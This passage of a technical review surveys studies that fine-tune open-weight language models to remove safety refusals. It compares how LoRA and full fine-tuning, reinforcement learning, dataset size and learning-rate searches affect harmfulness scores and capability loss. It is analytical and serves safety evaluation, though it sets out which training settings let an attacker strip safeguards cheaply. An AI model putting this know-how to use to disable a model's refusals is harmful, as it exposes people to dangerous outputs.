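
The most capable model fine-tuned in this group of studies is gpt-oss-120b. In its worst-case study, OpenAI added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI gives no figure for any loss on GPQA, so the result rules out a large drop but not one of a point or two.

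Achieving this result took what OpenAI calls mild tuning of the training settings. The researchers also had OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system and set out to imitate an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Their result is good evidence about a skilled, well-funded attacker, but weaker evidence about someone running supervised fine-tuning on a hundred examples, who may damage the model more.

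The same study shows how refusals can distort a comparison in the other direction. The released model scored zero on a set of free-response questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After training that removed refusals and also taught biology and web browsing, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. OpenAI attributes the model's gains in biology partly to its no longer refusing and partly to new ability. Comparing scores on such questions before and after training can't separate the two effects, and a large gain from removing refusals could easily hide a modest capability loss.

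The original model never refused cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals couldn't raise its score on them. Extra cybersecurity training improved results on professional-level hacking challenges only slightly, within the margin of error.

### Longer answers

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found the clearest sign of a hidden downside to safety removal. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then separately measured knowledge, compliance and the quality of ordinary answers.

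The knowledge test was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on facts related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Accuracy on the biology part ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and fine-tuning did not significantly change it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while models without safeguards complied with up to 95%.

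The quality test used 100 harmless trivia questions that required written answers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku rated the replies. The fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original models. The gap was smaller for larger models.

How the tests were scored helps explain the contrast. On WMDP, the model's answer was whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability as its first token. The model didn't have to write anything, so one that rambled, repeated itself or contradicted its own first sentence when writing could still get full marks.

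Fine-tuning on harmless examples also lowered the ratings, so harmful content wasn't necessary for the decline. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals by editing the weights, without training, the quality of the answers stayed about the same. These results suggest that the decline came from the fine-tuning itself rather than from the loss of refusals.

The 10 to 30 points may not accurately measure the loss of capability. A hundred trivia questions is a small sample, and a judge model may mark down changes in style, such as shorter or blunter answers, even when the facts are the same. There is also only one result per model and dataset, so less fine-tuning might have removed the refusals with less harm to the writing.

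Their main measure of danger is WMDP accuracy multiplied by the compliance rate, so it doesn't account for answer quality. A model with 85% accuracy that complied with 95% of requests would score 0.81 however badly it wrote. They acknowledge that the measure may be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones.

Small errors also matter more in long tasks. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the chance of getting each reasoning step right from 99% to 97%. Accuracy on one-step questions falls by two points. On a 20-step problem where every step must be right and errors are independent, accuracy falls from $0.99^{20}$, about 82%, to $0.97^{20}$, about 54%. Real models sometimes catch their own mistakes, so the true effect would be smaller. This is still one possible reason Yang and colleagues' models got worse at maths, where they had to write out their working, without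 a similar fall on MMLU, which was scored from the probabilities of the possible answers.

### What a stable MMLU score can hide

A stable MMLU score shows that a model has kept its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but researchers still infer from it that the model is undamaged. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) used 1,000 MMLU questions to check six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters after a weight edit that removed refusals. The largest change was a fall from 74.7% to 72.6% in Qwen3-32B, and the paper concludes that general capability was intact. Because the test cut each answer off after four tokens, it supports only the narrower conclusion that the models could still pick the right letter about as often as before.

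Even for picking letters, a stable score can conceal a lot of change. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count two kinds of question separately. Forgetting, $F$, is the share that the model answered correctly before training and incorrectly after. Backward transfer, $BT$, is the share that went the other way. The change in the overall score is only the difference:

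$$\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before} = BT - F$$

If a model's test score is the same before and after safety removal, it gained as many correct answers as it lost, which could be 1% of the questions or 15%. A model that has forgotten one drug interaction and learned another scores the same as before, but it is no use to someone who needs to know about the first.

*Synthesis by Design* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on the paper's own maths data lowered Qwen-2-7B's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.2% to 39.7%. The model went from right to wrong on 9.1% of the problems, so it must have gone from wrong to right on about 2.6% to produce the net loss of 6.5 points.

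Some of these changes are only luck. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. The expected forgetting from guessing alone is then

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

where $a$ is accuracy. Llama-2-13B-Chat went from 54.6% to 54.5% on MMLU in Yang and colleagues' test. With four options, the formula gives $0.454/3 \times 0.455$, or about 6.9%. Up to that level, questions that flipped from right to wrong would be no evidence of lost knowledge. Anything above it would be, even though the score barely moved. Yang and colleagues report only the totals, so their result can't distinguish between these cases.

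When training stops also adds uncertainty. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) saved eight versions of each model during ordinary reasoning training. Depending on the model and test, at least one saved version was right and the last version was wrong on 6.4% to 56.1% of questions. These figures overstate forgetting because eight attempts give a model more chances to be right by luck, but comparing only the original model with the last version would not have shown these changes.

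Other abilities can deteriorate while knowledge scores rise. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, trained models on legal or medical data and tested them on 28 benchmarks. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model trained on legal data gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on an instruction-following test, relative to its original scores, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. The fine-tuning was benign and used a mixture of about 60,000 examples, far more than most safety-removal runs, so safety removal may not cause a loss of the same size. Yang and colleagues' small runs show a similar pattern in places, with TyDiQA scores falling in five of the seven models in the table while MMLU scores stayed level.

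Calibration is even harder to infer from accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but increased calibration error by 13.1%. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how well a model's confidence separates its good answers from its bad ones. The effect of fine-tuning on this score varied from one epoch to the next, with drops of as much as 0.29 in a single epoch.

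Neither study removed safeguards, and none of the safety-removal comparisons above reports calibration. A fine-tuned model might therefore be as accurate as before, but its expressed confidence might be a worse guide to which answers are correct. Someone following its instructions for a long procedure would then have more trouble telling which steps to check.

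## Automated searches with a limit on capability loss

An automated search tries many training settings, tests the model after each run and keeps the run that an attacker would most want. Its result therefore doesn't depend on one choice of settings, as a single before-and-after comparison does. The most direct evidence on whether refusals can be removed with little capability loss comes from *TamperBench* (Hossain et al., February 2026), which ran such searches on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. It set a capability floor, counting a run only if the model kept at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score.

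### How the search works

Hossain and colleagues tried nine ways of tampering with each model. Eight fine-tune the model on harmful or harmless data. The ninth leaves the weights unchanged and alters the model's internal representation of the prompt.

An optimisation program ran 40 trials for each combination of 21 models and eight fine-tuning methods, or 6,720 trials in all. It used the results of earlier trials to choose the settings for later ones. The training set stayed at 1,350 examples, while the program mainly varied the number of steps, up to 1,024, and the learning rate, over a thousandfold range. Every trial ended with a StrongREJECT test and 560 questions from MMLU-Pro.

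The reported result for each model and method is the solution to

$$\max_{c}\; S(c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U(c)\ge 0.9\,U_0$$

where $c$ is a trial, $S$ is its StrongREJECT score, $U$ is the MMLU-Pro score after fine-tuning and $U_0$ is the score before. A model that started at 45% has to stay at or above 40.5%. If one trial reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.90 but left the model at 35%, and another reached 0.82 and left it at 42%, only the second would count.

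The program optimised only for harmfulness, and the researchers applied the limit on capability loss afterwards. As a result, some of the 40 trials tested settings that severely damaged the model's capabilities. An attacker who optimised for both harmfulness and capability might find better runs than the ones reported.

### Results under the 10% limit

Under the limit on capability loss, all 21 models had a highest StrongREJECT score above 0.74 across the nine methods. For models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without added defences, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. In 14 of the models, the highest score came from a method that adds jailbreak-style wording to the harmful examples. High scores don't depend on that method, since ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.81 to 0.82.

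Fine-tuning on harmless data did much less damage under the same kind of search. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 across the malicious methods and 0.35 across the two benign ones, which also used 1,350 examples.

Several of the 21 models had few refusals to lose, so the count somewhat overstates the evidence about refusals. Some are base models. Of ten answers the researchers read from the base version of Llama-3-1B, nine continued the prompt and none was a refusal. Harmful fine-tuning can raise such a model's score by teaching it to answer questions at all. Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before tampering. The instruction-tuned Llama models are a better test because they had substantial safety training, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88 after tampering.

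The best of 40 trials is also a poor guide to a typical run. Suppose 40 randomly chosen settings gave scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. The average would be 0.45, but the best would usually be close to 0.88. An attacker can also keep the best of 40 runs, but a provider judging an ordinary customer's run needs the average or, better still, the full distribution of scores.

### Relaxing the limit

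When Hossain and colleagues allowed MMLU-Pro scores to fall by 20% instead of 10%, harmfulness rose further, most noticeably in Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. Removing the limit often increased it again, but badly damaged some models. The most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Random guessing scores about 10%, so the model had lost more than four fifths of its score above chance.

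These comparisons used a small model as the judge, which gives lower scores than the judge used for the main results, so the 20% and unlimited figures can't be compared with the 0.74.

A model can score well for harmfulness after losing most of its ability because the judge rates how specific and convincing an answer is without checking whether it is true. Other judges make cruder mistakes. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) warns that its harmfulness classifier can flag repetitive or disfluent text as harmful when a model's training has gone wrong. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that two judges agreed less about smaller models, and suspect that incoherent answers were the cause. Without a limit on capability loss, a search that maximises a judge's score will tend to exploit such mistakes.

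### How much loss the limit allows

Passing the 10% limit is much weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because 560 questions can't measure a small loss. For a model that scores about 45%, the standard error of one measurement is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45\times 0.55}{560}}\approx 0.021$$

or 2.1 percentage points. The limit for the same model is 4.5 points, only about twice as large.

The relevant error is in the difference between the before and after measurements. It would be about 3 points if the two were independent, but it is smaller because both use the same questions and only those that change between right and wrong contribute. For a small difference over $n$ questions, the standard error is roughly $\sqrt{(F+BT)/n}$, where forgetting $F$ is the fraction of questions that change from right to wrong and backward transfer $BT$ is the fraction that change from wrong to right. If a fifth of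 the 560 answers change, the standard error is 1.9 points. With that error, a model that had really lost 6 points would pass the limit about one time in five.

Choosing the most harmful of the trials that pass makes this worse. If harmfulness and capability loss tend to rise together, the chosen trial will often be near the limit or have passed by luck, so its true loss is likely to be larger than its measured loss.

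"Negligible" forgetting needs a stricter definition, and a reasonable one is that the 95% confidence interval for the loss stays below one percentage point on both a broad knowledge test and a test where the model has to write out its reasoning. The one-point limit is a judgement, and someone could argue for half a point or two points. The 560-question subset is too small to meet any of these limits. Even if the measured score didn't change, the interval would allow a true loss of about 3.7 points, again assuming that a fifth of the answers changed. The full MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions, would reduce that to about 0.8 points.

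The limit is also relative to the model's starting score, so a model that starts lower can lose a larger share of its score above chance. A model that starts at 45% can lose 4.5 of its 35 points above chance, or about 13%. One of the defended models in the study started at 18%, so it could lose 1.8 of its 8 points above chance, or more than 20%.

A floor on MMLU-Pro scores may not protect abilities that the benchmark doesn't test. Hossain and colleagues found that other scores usually fall when MMLU-Pro scores do. But the floor works only if other abilities hold up whenever MMLU-Pro scores are stable, and their figures don't establish that. They also found no correlation between changes on MMLU-Pro and changes on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, so an evaluator worried about biological misuse would have to measure those skills separately.

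The main result shows that an attacker with the weights can make these models comply with harmful requests while keeping most of the capability that MMLU-Pro measures. The search was too coarse to determine whether the remaining loss is negligible.

### More examples and larger models

Hossain and colleagues also tested whether more data would help the attacker. They ran 70 trials of LoRA fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 64 harmful examples and another 70 with 3,000. The best StrongREJECT score rose by only about 0.07, from around 0.63 with 64 examples to around 0.7 with 3,000.

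This comparison is a useful addition to the experiments that vary only the number of examples, where a larger dataset also means more training steps. Here each dataset had its own search for good settings, so the smaller one was less likely to do worse merely because its training was too short. The gain is still a difference between two best results on one model, and part of it could be luck. The paper describes the stronger runs as having comparable MMLU-Pro scores, but also warns that the larger dataset may hinder capabilities.

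The preliminary runs on larger models used 64 examples and 30 trials each. With LoRA, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If the smaller models' scores come from the main searches, as they appear to, the larger models scored higher despite fewer trials and far fewer examples. This suggests that larger models are not more resistant to safety removal. The paper gives no MMLU-Pro scores for these runs, so they provide little evidence of how much capability the larger models lost.

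### Do harmfulness and capability loss rise together?

Across 48 combinations of model and tampering method, Hossain and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.39 between the change in capability (MMLU-Pro) and the change in harmfulness (StrongREJECT). Capability tended to fall more where harmfulness rose more. They describe the two measures as largely independent and conclude that neither can substitute for the other.

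The conclusion is right, but "largely independent" is somewhat too strong. If the 48 combinations were independent observations, the 95% interval would run from about −0.6 to −0.1, which excludes zero. They come from only six models, so the real uncertainty is greater. The combinations also included runs that went below the floor, since MMLU-Pro fell by at least 10% in 28 of the 48.

The correlation can't settle whether there is a range of doses that removes refusals cheaply. Take an invented model, tested at six increasing doses:

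| Dose | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT score | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| MMLU-Pro score | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 40% | 30% |

At the third and fourth doses, this model is as harmful as it ever becomes and has lost no capability. The rank correlation between the two rows is still −0.48, slightly stronger than the one in the study. A model that steadily lost capability as it became more harmful could give the same correlation if the measurements were very noisy. The 48 combinations also include both benign and harmful fine-tuning, so some of the correlation may reflect differences between methods rather than dose.

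### Other studies that measure both outcomes

*A Few Steps Further* comes closest to tracking both safety removal and capability loss as fine-tuning increases, with curves for eight undefended models at three learning rates. Its capability score averages four multiple-choice tests with 600 questions in total, which again gives a standard error of about 2 points. Each run raised its learning rate gradually over the first 337 steps, so at step 10 the rate was only about 3% of its peak. Ten steps at the peak rate could do much more damage than the curves show at step 10.

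*Token Buncher* fine-tuned three models on 4,000 harmful examples for two epochs at three learning rates. The highest rate was 50 times the lowest for the Qwen models and 20 times for Ministral. A classifier labeled the answers to the StrongREJECT prompts as safe or unsafe.

| Model | Learning rate | Unsafe answers | MMLU-Pro | Relative change in MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Before training | 9.3% | 44.9% | | 81.0% |
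| | Lowest | 32.9% | 40.0% | −10.8% | 74.8% |
| | Middle | 65.2% | 38.0% | −15.4% | 36.4% |
| | Highest | 64.5% | 37.4% | −16.7% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before training | 5.8% | 57.2% | | 89.4% |
| | Lowest | 30.0% | 57.1% | −0.3% | 87.6% |
| | Middle | 65.5% | 49.6% | −13.4% | 33.2% |
| | Highest | 68.1% | 45.8% | −20.0% | 49.4% |
| Ministral-8B | Before training | 20.1% | 42.6% | | 73.0% |
| | Lowest | 69.0% | 38.6% | −9.3% | 74.2% |
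| | Middle | 64.9% | 35.8% | −15.9% | 70.4% |
| | Highest | 70.9% | 38.0% | −10.8% | 43.2% |

Only two of the nine runs would pass a 10% limit. The limit would barely hinder an attacker on Ministral, because the lowest rate damaged safety nearly as much as the highest. On Qwen2.5-7B, it would cut the share of unsafe answers by more than half.

*Token Buncher* tests only three learning rates, too few to support its conclusion that supervised fine-tuning faces a strict trade-off between harmfulness and capability. In the Qwen results, the two lowest rates differ tenfold, and each run was long, with no intermediate measurements reported. The *TamperBench* searches covered many more settings and found that models of similar size could become very harmful within the 10% limit. The trade-off probably exists at the doses *Token Buncher* tested, but a better choice of dose avoids much of it.

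A limit on MMLU-Pro loss can miss a larger loss in maths. At the highest rate, Ministral lost 10.8% of its MMLU-Pro score and 41% of its GSM8K score. A search with a slightly looser MMLU-Pro limit would have accepted this model, even though it had lost much of its ability in grade-school maths.

The capability lost to a given amount of fine-tuning also depends on the model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HarmRLVR*, fine-tuned five models on 64 harmful examples. All five gave fully harmful answers to between 85% and 96% of the AdvBench requests. Accuracy on classification and maths tests fell from 78.3% to 66.1% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 81.0% to 67.4% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but stayed within 0.2 points in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose in the fifth model, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Ratings of the two Llama models' conversation hardly changed,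 so testing conversation alone would not have revealed their loss. Liu and colleagues tested each model at its most harmful epoch, and the Llama models might have lost less capability at an earlier epoch.

Reinforcement learning seems to preserve capability better. In *Token Buncher*, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of unsafe answers to 78.6%, while the model's score fell by 0.1 points on MMLU-Pro and 0.2 on GSM8K. The other two models lost 0.6 and 1.2 points on MMLU-Pro. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, accuracy rose in four of the five models and fell from 81.0% to 75.3% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These results come nearest to negligible forgetting, although neither paper gives confidence intervals for the losses.

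*GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on 15 models and, instead of setting a floor on capability, multiplied the share of successful harmful requests by the share of original capability that remained. The average product was 0.81 with a full set of training prompts and 0.79 with a single prompt. On three of the models, the researchers also halved the training set repeatedly until one prompt was left, and the combined score remained competitive with that of earlier methods. However, one prompt involves more training than one supervised example, because the model generates many different answers to it and learns from them. The researchers also tuned the settings for each family of models to avoid losing capability, so these results also come from a skilled attacker.

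Multiplying the share of harmful requests a model complies with by the share of capability it keeps avoids setting an arbitrary minimum for capability, but it lets high compliance offset lost capability. A model that complies with every request and keeps 70% of its capability gets the same score, 0.70, as one that complies with 70% of requests and keeps all of its capability. Averaging the capability tests first can also hide a loss on one of them. After training on one prompt, gpt-oss-20b fell from 0.69 to 0.59 on a test of instruction following, a relative loss of 14%. But its MMLU score rose from 0.49 to 0.55 and its HellaSwag score from 0.40 to 0.47, so on a simple average of the six tests Russinovich and colleagues used, the model kept about 103% of its original capability.

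## Comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning

Some of the studies above used LoRA and others used full fine-tuning, so differences between their results could come from the method as well as the dose. LoRA needs much less compute, and Lermen and colleagues used it to remove a 70-billion-parameter model's refusals on only one GPU. The risk depends on whether LoRA needs a smaller or larger dose than full fine-tuning to remove refusals, and on whether the model loses more or less capability for the same removal. A fair comparison on either question requires a learning rate suited to each method.

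### What rank limits

A low rank limits how varied LoRA's change to a weight matrix can be, no matter how long training lasts. How much this matters depends on what the model has to learn.

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on about 110,000 programming questions with answers, using LoRA and full fine-tuning, after searching for a good learning rate for each. On a test of writing short Python programs, LoRA scored 0.358 at rank 16, 0.417 at rank 64 and 0.498 at rank 256, which matched full fine-tuning's 0.497. The low ranks that most people use therefore limited the model's performance.

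Biderman and colleagues also analyzed the weight changes from full fine-tuning on billions of tokens of Python code. Accounting for 90% of the variation in these changes took 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical LoRA rank provides. Biderman and colleagues point out that the task may need fewer, since a low-rank solution might exist that full fine-tuning doesn't find. They also note that adding slight random noise to a weight matrix produces a similar pattern.

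Removing refusals probably requires changing a model's weights in far fewer directions than learning to program does. *Safety at One Shot* found that 20 directions accounted for most of the gradient from a single refusal example, so even a low-rank LoRA should be able to remove refusals.

### Why LoRA needs a higher learning rate

LoRA's change to a weight matrix is usually

$$\Delta W = s\,BA, \qquad s = \frac{\alpha}{r}$$

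where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ the scaling constant. $B$ starts at zero, so the first step changes only $B$. AdamW moves each entry of $B$ by about the learning rate $\eta$. Each entry of $\Delta W$ is then $s$ times a sum of $r$ products, each about $a\eta$ in size, where $a$ is the typical size of the entries in $A$. If the signs are mixed, the products partly cancel and the sum grows with the square root of $r$:

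$$|\Delta W_{ij}| \approx s\,\sqrt{r}\,a\,\eta$$

With the invented but realistic values $s = 2$, $r = 16$ and $a = 0.01$, the entry moves by 0.08$\eta$. In full fine-tuning, AdamW would move the same entry by about $\eta$, so LoRA needs about 12 times the learning rate to match full fine-tuning on the first step.

This estimate is rough because $A$ also begins to change after the first step, but it agrees fairly well with experiments. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA's best learning rates were about ten times those of full fine-tuning, and O'Neill and colleagues put the factor at roughly 33.

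Comparing the two methods at the same learning rate can favour either one. Suppose the best rate is $2\times10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning and $2\times10^{-4}$ for LoRA. If both use the lower rate, LoRA barely changes the model, so it seems to preserve both safety and capabilities better. If both use the higher rate, full fine-tuning may badly damage the model, and LoRA again seems to preserve capabilities better, but this time because the rate is too high for full fine-tuning.

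Comparisons between ranks have the same problem. If $\alpha$ stays at 32 while the rank rises from 16 to 256, $s$ falls from 2 to 0.125, and by the formula above the first step shrinks to a quarter. If $\alpha$ rises with the rank so that $s$ stays at 2, the first step becomes four times larger. Either way, the experiment changes the dose along with the rank. Biderman and colleagues found that setting $\alpha$ to twice the rank was crucial at high ranks, and that raising the learning rate did not make up for a low $\alpha$. They note that some earlier researchers who concluded that rank made no difference had left $\alpha$ fixed.

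### Whether LoRA removes refusals at a smaller dose

In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Qi and colleagues compared full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7b-Chat with LoRA and two other methods that train small additions to a model. They trained on 100 harmful examples and searched for the best settings for each method, as an attacker would. The harmfulness rate reached 80.0% with full fine-tuning and 80.6% with LoRA, a difference of two requests out of 330. The other two methods reached 67.6% and 42.4%, even though they trained for more epochs.

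The LoRA run lasted twice as many epochs as the full fine-tuning run, so it took 100 steps instead of 50. The appendix reports results only from the end of each run, so it doesn't show whether LoRA needed the extra steps.

LoRA seemed more dangerous when Qi and colleagues trained the same model on Alpaca for one epoch, with a harmfulness rate of 25.2%, compared with 16.1% for full fine-tuning. They used the recommended settings for each method, including a batch size of 16 for LoRA and 128 for full fine-tuning, so LoRA took eight times as many steps. In their separate experiments on batch size, full fine-tuning with a batch size of 16 gave a rate of 23.6%, which is within the margin of error of the LoRA result. Most of the difference between the methods therefore seems to come from the batch size. The difference still matters to customers who use the recommended settings, because LoRA did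 more damage with them.

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal et al., 2024) found a more consistent disadvantage for LoRA. Zong and colleagues studied LLaVA, a model that can answer questions about images, which its developers built by fine-tuning the text-only chat model Vicuna on mostly harmless instructions. They compared versions trained on identical data with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and tested them on harmful requests without images. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase.

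| Model | Training data | Method | AdvBench | AdvBench with a jailbreak phrase | Unsafe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None (Vicuna) | | 3.3% | 69.4% | 9.5% |
| | Original | Full | 6.5% | 78.3% | 26.5% |
| | Original | LoRA | 10.6% | 82.3% | 31.0% |
| | Cleaned | Full | 5.8% | 73.3% | 22.5% |
| | Cleaned | LoRA | 6.0% | 76.0% | 21.5% |
| 13B | None (Vicuna) | | 0.4% | 49.8% | 5.5% |
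| | Original | Full | 2.1% | 74.2% | 10.0% |
| | Original | LoRA | 4.4% | 82.7% | 14.5% |
| | Cleaned | Full | 1.7% | 63.5% | 6.5% |
| | Cleaned | LoRA | 1.0% | 63.3% | 10.5% |

With the original data, attacks succeeded more often against the LoRA version in all six comparisons. Zong and colleagues had expected the opposite, since LoRA modifies fewer parameters. They conjectured that LoRA learns more effectively from a small number of examples, so it learns more from the few harmful ones in a large dataset. Llama-Guard had flagged 247 harmful examples in LLaVA's training data.

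To test this, they removed the harmful examples they had identified and trained both versions again. Attacks then succeeded more often against the LoRA version in three of the six comparisons and less often in the other three. They take this as confirmation of the conjecture. It is reasonable evidence, because if LoRA eroded refusals faster regardless of the data, removing those examples should not have eliminated its disadvantage.

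One gap remained after cleaning, on the unsafe XSTest prompts, which test whether a model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with similar wording. The 13B LoRA version failed on nine more of the 200 prompts than the fully fine-tuned version before cleaning and eight more after. Each method was run only once per dataset, so this gap could be due to chance, as could some of the gaps that closed.

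The test also can't show why LoRA learned more from the harmful examples. A higher effective learning rate would have the same result, because each rare example would change the model more. The conjecture may therefore be right about these runs even if the effect isn't inherent to LoRA.

The results differ for newer models. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared methods for removing refusals from four models and then restoring them. They fine-tuned each model on 390 harmful examples and had three judge models vote on its answers to 1,900 unsafe questions. Most of their methods trained only small additions to the model, but they also ran full fine-tuning as a check. The last column shows ORPO, the training objective that also teaches the model to prefer one answer over another, in this case the unsafe one. ORPO trained the same kind of LoRA matrices, at the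 same rank of 16.

| Model | Unsafe answers before | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | ORPO with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1% | 73.6% | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.1% | 78.1% | 79.2% | 77.4% |
| GLM-4-9B | 24.8% | 75.4% | 80.1% | 69.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.2% | 8.9% | 51.3% | 79.6% |

LoRA and full fine-tuning were almost equally effective on Llama and Mistral, and full fine-tuning was somewhat stronger on GLM. On Gemma, LoRA barely worked, while full fine-tuning made half of the answers unsafe. The ORPO result shows that a rank-16 change can make nearly 80% of Gemma's answers unsafe, so ordinary LoRA training must have failed to find one that does.

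The amount of fine-tuning could plausibly explain Gemma's apparent resistance to LoRA. Zhang, Li and colleagues used one fixed learning rate for ordinary LoRA training on all four models and did not search for a better one for Gemma. In Asif and Amiri's experiments, ordinary LoRA training on only ten harmful examples left Gemma 2 models refusing no more than a third of harmful requests. The studies used different data and scoring, but together they suggest that this resistance depends on the training settings.

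*TamperBench* compared full fine-tuning with LoRA by running a separate search for each. Under the capability floor, the best StrongREJECT scores averaged 0.82 for full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA across the 21 models. Hossain and colleagues searched the same range of learning rates for both methods. This was fair because the range included the rates that usually suit each method, and the selected rate could differ between them.

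These averages compare the most harmful acceptable run for each method, which may have been a long one, so they don't show which method needs fewer steps to make a model harmful. Six steps were enough to remove most refusals from Llama-2-7b-Chat with full fine-tuning and from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA. The models and data differ too much to say that one method is faster, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that LoRA needs thousands of steps.

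### Whether LoRA costs less capability

When Hossain and colleagues lifted the limit on capability loss, the most damaged model they describe was a fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. In a separate LoRA search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the most harmful runs had capability drops that they call moderate. This fits the idea that LoRA damages capabilities less than full fine-tuning, but the evidence is weak because the models and datasets differ.

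Removing the capability floor is also a poor way to compare how much capability the two methods destroy. A search that ignores capability keeps the run with the highest harmfulness score, even if another run was almost as harmful and lost far less capability. Full fine-tuning's average of 0.82 with the floor in place shows that it can usually remove refusals without such a collapse.

LoRA can also reduce a model's capabilities, and its low rank does not guarantee that the loss will be small. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that LoRA training on harmful examples lowered the average score on four capability tests in every model, from 76.4 to 67.7 in Llama, 66.4 to 62.2 in Mistral, 78.2 to 69.5 in GLM and 77.6 to 74.6 in Gemma. They give no such scores for full fine-tuning, so their results can't show which method causes the smaller loss.

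Part of Llama's loss came from formatting. On BoolQ, the reading test with yes-or-no questions, 21.6% of its answers did not follow the required format and so counted as wrong. The maths scores are also imprecise. All are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the researchers used only 64 problems, and a score near 70% on so few has a standard error of almost six points.

Capability loss varied widely even among methods closely related to LoRA. AdaLoRA, a variant that gives more rank to the matrices where it seems most useful, made 76.0% of Llama's answers unsafe, slightly more than ordinary LoRA did. The model's average capability score was 77.5, about a point higher than before training. A low-rank change could therefore remove Llama's refusals with almost no measured capability loss, and the nine points that ordinary LoRA lost were avoidable.

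LoRA had no advantage in capability in the LLaVA comparison either. Zong and colleagues averaged scores on MMLU and an instruction-following test, and in all four pairs the LoRA version scored 0.4 to 2.3 points lower than the fully fine-tuned one.

The best evidence that LoRA preserves more capability than full fine-tuning comes from ordinary fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting with three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science. After training on programming questions, the average score was 0.509 with LoRA at rank 64 and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. But the rank-64 model also learned less about programming, and models usually forget less when training changes them less.

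It is fairer to compare how much each method forgets for the same amount of learning. On the programming questions, LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning but forgot less. It also forgot less than full fine-tuning with weight decay or dropout, two standard ways of stopping a model from fitting its training data too closely. On maths problems, however, full fine-tuning offered the better balance between learning and forgetting. It scored 0.642 on GSM8K after four epochs, while LoRA at rank 256 peaked at 0.634 after eight. By the sixteenth epoch, both had forgotten about the same amount, with LoRA scoring 0.567 and full fine-tuning 0.559 on the tests of forgetting.

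Biderman and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to say whether LoRA and full fine-tuning offer fundamentally different trade-offs. They also used far more fine-tuning than most safety-removal runs. The programming dataset alone contained about 73 million tokens, and they trained each model on it up to 16 times. They started from a base model that had no refusals to remove, so the results can't show how much a model would forget under either method in the few steps it takes to remove refusals.

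### Adding refusals

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, compared the two methods for training models to refuse more, rather than less. They fine-tuned three models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers, without any general data. The table shows how often new jailbreaks succeeded, along with scores on MMLU and on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems.

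| Model | Method | Successful jailbreaks | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before training | 40.05% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| | Full | 0.05% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| | LoRA | 7.80% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before training | 18.30% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| | Full | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| | LoRA | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
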